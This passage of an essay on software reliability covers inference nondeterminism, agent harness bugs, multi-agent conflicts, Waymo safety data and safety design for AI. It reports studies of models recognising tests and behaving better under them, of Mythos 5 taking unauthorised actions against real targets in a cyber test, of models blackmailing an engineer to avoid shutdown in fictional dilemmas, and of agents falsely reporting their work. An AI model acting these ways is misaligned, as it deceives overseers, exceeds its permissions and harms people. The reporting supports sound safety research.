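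The third was a bug. To save money and time, the harness was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. But once the bug began to affect a session, it happened at every turn. A test with a simulated clock, like FoundationDB's, could have skipped the idle hour and checked what the harness sent on the next few turns. This would have taken little effort, but someone had to think of testing an idle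 session for more than one turn.

Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The company doesn't say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on correct changes.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

An engineer who sends the same prompt again to investigate a bad answer may get a different one, because models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Setting a value called the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but the answers can still differ.

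The underlying cause is rounding. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10<sup>20</sup>, so it disappears. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added.

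In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He showed that the order of additions varies mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Many people had assumed the cause was threads on a graphics chip finishing at different times, but a chip that repeats the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

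*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and must add up rows of four numbers. If there is one row, each processor adds half of it, and the chip combines the two sums. If there are four rows, each processor adds whole rows from left to right. For the row 10<sup>20</sup>, 0, −10<sup>20</sup>, 0.1, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 0.1.

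In a real model the differences are usually tiny. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, because a small change can affect which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. He asked a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

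To the user, this looks like a race condition, since the answer depends on when other people's requests arrive. But a data race detector would find nothing, because the threads are properly synchronised.

### The price of repeatable answers

He rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. On a different test with a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds, even after some optimisation, compared with 26 seconds for the originals. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports this as a 61.5 per cent loss of throughput, but that figure is the increase in running time, and throughput fell by 38 per cent.

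The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, soon adopted these routines, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Gond, Kamath and colleagues found in *LLM-42* (2026) that SGLang's repeatable mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 per cent on large jobs. The slowdown also affected users who didn't need repeatable answers. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed one, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415.

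Their alternative works in three steps:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the two runs agree, it releases the tokens. If not, it keeps those before the first difference, takes the next token from the second run and continues from there.

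When one request in eleven had to be repeatable, this method produced 911 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues' simpler system processes each prompt by itself, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. The padding wastes some computation but lets the chip keep using its fast routines. Throughput was 15 to 324 per cent higher than with routines that ignore batch size.

It is hard to show by testing that a server is repeatable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that two models gave to possible next tokens under different batch sizes and other conditions. They tested four configurations of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, that were meant to be repeatable. With a Llama model, three of the four gave identical scores throughout. With a Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. In vLLM's repeatable mode, changing how the server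 divided a long prompt altered the Gemma scores in all 90 comparisons. Such differences don't always change the answer, but an engineer who had tested only the Llama model could easily have trusted the software too much.

Qin and colleagues therefore built a server, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that its scores do not depend on these conditions. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof of its main program takes about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of code, and the server is slower than ordinary ones and works on only one graphics chip. The proof also doesn't show that the scores are correct, since a server that always returned zero would satisfy the specification. The proof assumes that the compiler works properly, and the compiler behind Anthropic's fault did not.

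### Bugs between the model and the harness

Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, its harness would still have to handle answers that its programmers had not expected. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied failures that occur only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles the response badly. They collected all 32,373 reports up to April 2026 from the trackers of four open-source projects: two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Filters left 3,037 bug reports that involved a call to a model and had enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these and kept 255, or 8.4 per cent.

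They sorted the failures into five groups by what the user saw:

- In 108 cases the agent gave a wrong result without any warning.
- In 71 the session crashed or could not continue.
- In 34 an error message appeared in place of an answer.
- In 33 the agent kept repeating an action that did not work.
- In 9 it stopped responding.

They also identified eight kinds of model behaviour that triggered the failures:

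| What the model did | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | A sub-agent took its parent's task as its own and tried to start further sub-agents |
| Gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 | The model left out the name of the colleague it wanted to ask |
| Used the wrong message format | 49 | The model replied in ordinary conversation when the harness expected a labelled action |
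| Took a valid action that the harness could not manage | 23 | A command timed out, and the harness waited forever for a process it had failed to stop |
| Made a false statement about its work | 20 | The model reported browser tests with tools it had no access to |
| Returned nothing | 12 | The harness silently dropped the user's last prompt |
| Produced or fetched too much text | 11 | A request for one database record returned ten thousand |
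| Named a tool or setting that did not exist | 11 | The harness looked up the name and crashed |

The command that timed out involved an ordinary concurrency fault. The harness stopped the main process but not a second process that it had started. The second process kept an output channel open, and the harness waited for the channel to close. Any program that runs other programs can have this fault.

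In other cases the harness largely determined how serious the failure was. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI more often passed the error back to the model, which could try again, but this led to a loop in 13 of 29 cases. A harness that checks values before running a tool and limits the number of retries could prevent both the crashes and the loops. Such checks help less when the model ignores an instruction or invents a result, because the text looks normal. Of the 87 bugs that began in these two ways, 72 gave no warning.

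These bugs are hard to reproduce because they appear only when the model gives a particular response. That response may depend on a long conversation, the state of the user's files and the version of the model. Chen and colleagues recommend a form of record and replay, in which the response is saved and fed to the harness in a test, so that nobody has to wait for the model to produce it again. This works well for a single bad response, but if a fix changes what the harness sends to the model, the saved responses to later messages may no longer apply.

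People also disagreed about what to repair. In 168 of the 255 cases, users blamed the harness or submitted a change to it. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed the failure to the model in 39. In most of the others, they took no clear position or did not reply.

Like other samples drawn from bug trackers, this one probably undercounts silent failures. It also excludes closed products such as Claude Code, and bugs that attracted little discussion.

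### Mostly ordinary bugs

An earlier, broader study of agent software, *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), classified 1,268 bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the code-hosting site GitHub and the forums of the AI company Hugging Face. On Stack Overflow, the most common types were faulty program logic (23 per cent), trouble with software libraries (19 per cent) and wrong configuration (18 per cent). Bad prompts, failures to interpret the model's output and tasks the model could not do together made up only 16 per cent of bugs on Stack Overflow and 8 per cent on GitHub.

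About 61 per cent of the Stack Overflow bugs caused a crash, compared with 28 per cent of Chen and colleagues' cases. Much of the difference probably comes from how the cases were collected. People often ask for help on Stack Overflow while still trying to get a program to run, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for failures that depended on the model's response.

Islam and colleagues have no category for timing faults and would probably count a race as faulty logic, so their figures don't measure how common races are in agents. They found that most of the bugs developers reported were of kinds that also occur in programs without a language model.

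### Agents that share files

Developers increasingly run several agents at once on the same project. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control, gives an example of what can go wrong. Agent A reads a file of shared functions and starts writing a program that uses one of them. Meanwhile, agent B renames that function. When agent A finishes, its program calls the function by a name that no longer exists.

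Two agents can also overwrite each other's work. *S-Bus* (2026) defines this as both agents reading the same version of something and then saving changes based on it without reading it again. This is the same lost update as with the shared counter, but an agent may take minutes between reading and writing, whereas a thread may take nanoseconds. If an agent takes two minutes over a file that others change once every ten minutes on average, there is an 18 per cent chance that the file will change in the meantime.

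Edits can also conflict when a single agent and a person work on the same file. A Codex user in Chen and colleagues' sample complained that the agent had overwritten the user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the model needed to change instead. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which old contents of a file remain in the agent's record of the conversation after the file has changed.

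Ordinary locks suit agents badly. Agent A would have to hold its lock from reading the file until it finished its work, and *CoAgent* (2026) points out that every other agent needing the same files would have to wait for the whole task. The version check that the Codex user proposed avoids this. STORM, a system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), rejects an agent's edit if the agent's view of the files is out of date. The agent then has to read them again and may have to redo several minutes of work. The check must also cover files that the agent has only read, because in the example of the renamed function, nobody else changed the file that agent A was writing. Tracking what an agent has read is difficult, and in one test S-Bus observed only 26 per cent of reads.

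Giving agents their own copies of the project stops them from overwriting each other's work but postpones conflicts until somebody combines the copies. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes) were open at the same time as others. When the researchers tried to merge 747 overlapping pairs, the changes clashed in 20 per cent of pairs from the same kind of agent and 42 per cent of pairs from different kinds. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that mixing agents may not be the cause of the difference. In 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, the rates were 43 and 28 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

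These clashes are the easier cases, because the merging software detects them and reports them so they can be resolved. It would combine agent A's new program with agent B's renamed function without reporting a conflict, since the two changes are in different files. A test that ran the combined program would probably catch the mistake. If both agents had instead changed what the program calculates, the combined program might run normally but give wrong results.

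It is unclear how common such faults are in practice. CoAgent cites an audit that examined more than 200 records of agents working together and attributed over a third of the failures to poor coordination, but that category includes misunderstandings between agents as well as stale reads and lost updates.

Agents can also waste effort without damaging anything. In an experiment reported in *Before the Pull Request* (2026), 78 per cent of the agents' work repeated what another agent had already done. When they recorded their tasks in a shared log that allowed additions but no deletions, repeated work fell to zero and useful output more than tripled. An ordinary shared file could not safely replace the log, because it lost entries when several agents wrote to it at once.

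## Whether the same lessons hold for learned models

The harness around a model is conventional software, which engineers can test, repair and design like any other. Training produces the model itself by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on examples or rewards. A learned model therefore has no source code that sets out what it should do in each case, and usually no complete specification either. The case for design rests on the claims that tests miss the rare faults that matter, that later repairs are unreliable, and that good design prevents or contains faults. The evidence for those claims came from conventional software, so they need checking again for learned models.

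### How many miles show that a car is safe

Automated cars, which rely on learned models to interpret what their sensors detect, are the best-known case of trying to prove safety from a record of use. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles without a death is

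n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

For 95 per cent confidence, n is 275 million miles, the same figure the 3/T rule gives. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they put the cars on sale.

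By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost exactly the distance in the calculation, but the record includes at least one death. The news article *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck the rider. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, with a 21 per cent chance of one or none. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. If its cars caused 80 per cent fewer deaths than the 2013 rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87 per cent chance of showing that their rate was lower. These calculations use a national rate that includes freeways,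 so they are only a rough guide to a service that has mostly driven on city streets.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, whereas average human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. Crashes with any injury were 82 per cent less frequent. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. A difference of 80 per cent can be detected over far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion, which assumed a 20 per cent improvement.

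Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing Waymo's new, well-equipped cars with all human drivers, including those in old cars, may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study that compared its cars with recent-model cars and still found 90 per cent fewer injury claims, so newer equipment is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that unusual cases can get too little weight in combined totals. Construction sites may be one such case. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars drove around them. Its published comparison leaves out freeways, so the crash rates could not have revealed this problem.

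Waymo's total also combines many software versions, though strictly the count should restart with each one, as it does after a repair to any program. Waymo replies that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research and that it assesses each new version separately before release. The record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its software than about the version now on the road. Waymo obtained this evidence by carrying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not get it before release.

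### Models that recognise a test

All such calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Conventional software can behave differently because of the probe effect, or because somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did to get diesel cars through emissions tests. A language model may do so without anyone intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and it can detect signs that a situation is artificial.

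*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Anthropic has also looked for such awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company linked it to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

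Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Now suppose it recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Its chance of passing all 300 rises to 55 per cent, and testers would need about 1,500 tests to bring that chance back down to 5 per cent. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough. Testers don't usually know what share of their tests a model recognises, and that share may be highest for the dramatic situations that matter most.

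A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

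Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

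Dijkstra's point that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence applies even more strongly to language models that can recognize when they are being tested. A failure still shows that the model can misbehave, but passing the tests is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere than it would be for a program that cannot detect testing.

### Retraining as repair

When developers find bad behaviour in a model, they can train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far such a repair extends beyond the cases that prompted it. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured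 how often each still misbehaved in three dilemmas of this kind:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

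Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the model refusing to do something very similar to what the test measured. Explaining the reasons helped much more. Training on examples of advice worked as well as the best direct training and used about a twenty-eighth of the text, although in those examples a person, not the AI, had to decide what to do.

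Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

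Training a model on cases like those in a test resembles the Mozilla patches that made a failure rarer without removing it, and may be even more misleading. A programmer who narrows a timing window can still catch the remaining fault by running the same test for longer, but this kind of training makes the test a poorer guide to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky for this reason, though they think it is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's rules.

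All this evidence comes from one company's models, mostly its small and medium-sized ones. The audits cover a limited set of situations, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. They also don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

Retraining a model differs from patching software because a model has no faulty line to correct. When MySQL's programmers gave each thread its own copy of a variable, anyone reading the change could see that the threads could no longer overwrite each other's value. Retraining slightly changes a large number of weights, and nobody can tell from reading those changes which other behaviours they affect. Developers therefore have to rely on further tests, including tests that the model may recognise.

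The result of retraining also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to act, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. A repair that works on one model may therefore have a different effect on its successor.

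Retraining also has an advantage over patching, and in this respect it is closer to a change of design. A patch to one error handler doesn't improve the others, whereas training a model to give good advice improved the model's own conduct in situations the training didn't cover.

### Design around a model

For a learned component, design mostly means deciding what the model is allowed to do and what happens when it is wrong, because nobody can yet design a model's weights the way a programmer designs a data structure.

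The simplest measure is to limit what the model is permitted to do. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Without that access, Mythos 5 could not have reached outside systems over the internet, however it identified its targets. But this restriction makes the tests less realistic, just as an agent with fewer permissions can do less useful work.

An interlock works in a similar way when the model needs some authority. For example, a bank could let an agent prepare payments but have a separate program block any payment above a fixed limit until a person approves it. Engineers can specify that program and prove that it works for every possible request from the model. The proof would not rule out the agent sending a thousand small payments to a thief unless the specification also limited the total.

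Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller does the normal work while a runtime monitor checks the system. The monitor hands control to a simple, well-verified controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

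An automated car could use the same idea. Suppose it travels at 20 metres a second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and can slow by 5 metres a second every second. It covers 4 metres before braking starts and 40 metres while braking, so the monitor has to apply the brakes when an obstacle is 44 metres away. Engineers can verify such a rule completely. But the monitor needs the obstacle's position, and if that comes from the same learned model that drives the car, the monitor will not brake for a pedestrian the model fails to detect. A separate radar would make the monitor more independent of the model. The fallback must also be safe. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but less safe on a freeway, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

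Monitors for language-model agents are harder to build because no formula separates a dangerous command from a harmless one. Developers therefore often use a second model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such review possible are weakening. A second model is also a poor substitute for an interlock if similar training has given both models the same blind spots, just as several versions of one program may share the same faults.

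The harness can enforce the limits and run the monitors only if it works correctly itself. The faults already described in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini-CLI show why it needs its own specification and tests.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Good components don't guarantee a good system, whether the components are threads or agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model. In the main experiment, each single agent or team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

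The ordinary team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part and could not message each other. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times. After allowing for differences between the five models, they estimated how many more sepsis cases other arrangements caught than the ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Difference in cases caught (percentage points) |
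| --- | --- |
| One agent working alone | +24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 |
| Team with one programmer in charge of safety | +26.4 |
| Team with both the specification and the safety lead | +31.8 |

Of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data, the single agent's program caught nearly seven more than the ordinary team's did. The group chat's advantage could be due to chance. Several other obvious remedies did not work reliably either, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for the safety of the whole program. The safety lead could change any file and had to make sure that the finished program was safe.

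Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in the ordinary team were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. The written specification seems instead to have worked by making each agent more cautious, and it did not lead them to test more.

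The results varied widely between models and tasks. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on the sepsis task (59 points) and the smallest on a second task, recommending news articles (3 points). A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore poor evidence of how a team will perform on a different task. On the news task, combining a safety lead with a specification was again the most reliable arrangement, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well.

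The study used only Anthropic's models, and one of those models judged from the transcripts what each agent had done. The safety score also reflects the choice of how readily to treat patients as much as skill in identifying cases, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case at great expense. But the comparison varied the team's structure while keeping the model and task the same, which studies of human software projects can rarely do, so it is good evidence that design decisions affect how safely these agents work. A safety lead runs on the same model as the other agents, so it is not an independent interlock.

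### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods that combine three things:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

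The guarantee can be a limit on probability instead of a certainty. For example, the world model for a battery that supports an electricity grid might cover demand, weather and equipment failures, and the verifier might show that the battery's chance of overheating in any year is below one in a million. The AI could be too complex for anyone to understand, as long as a simpler program could check each plan before the battery carried it out.

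The main objection is that nobody may be able to supply the world model or the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols, not the physical world. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists. The specification is also hard to write, because "do no harm" has no agreed mathematical form. CompCert's proof left out a limit on the size of one number in a processor instruction, even though a processor is much easier to describe than a patient or a city.

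Supporters of the approach reply that a specification can forbid a few outcomes in one limited setting, and err on the side of caution, without defining everything people value. The world model can include uncertainty, for example as several competing theories of how the equipment behaves, and a plan would have to be safe under all of them. AI could also help write the specification and the world model, and people would review the results. A monitor could compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a fallback when they diverge.

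These replies are convincing for the battery. They are much weaker for a general assistant that writes software, gives medical advice and negotiates by email, because its surroundings include people and its harmful actions may look like useful ones. Work done with AI help also still needs careful review, as ChatGPT's one-step model of an Enactor showed.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance generally calls for several kinds of evidence instead of relying on a test record. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (2024) calls for developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and monitor the system in service. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them, not fully autonomous systems. The agency proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025.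 Developers who define the operating conditions have to state where a clean record does not apply, which addresses the record's most important weakness for Waymo's freeway service.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which in 1987 insisted on hardware interlocks for the Therac-25, has published guidance on retraining. The final version, reissued in August 2025, lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device get approval in advance for certain changes. The maker must describe the changes, assess their risks, and explain how it will collect data, retrain the model and test the result. This allows retraining to be planned before a failure, but a failure may still call for a change nobody planned. That change needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety.

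In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with partners in Australia and other countries, published principles for using AI in the systems that control power stations, water supplies and factories. The agencies call for people to oversee the AI and for plants to be able to keep running safely if it fails. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The Therac-20 similarly relied on circuits separate from its software for safety.
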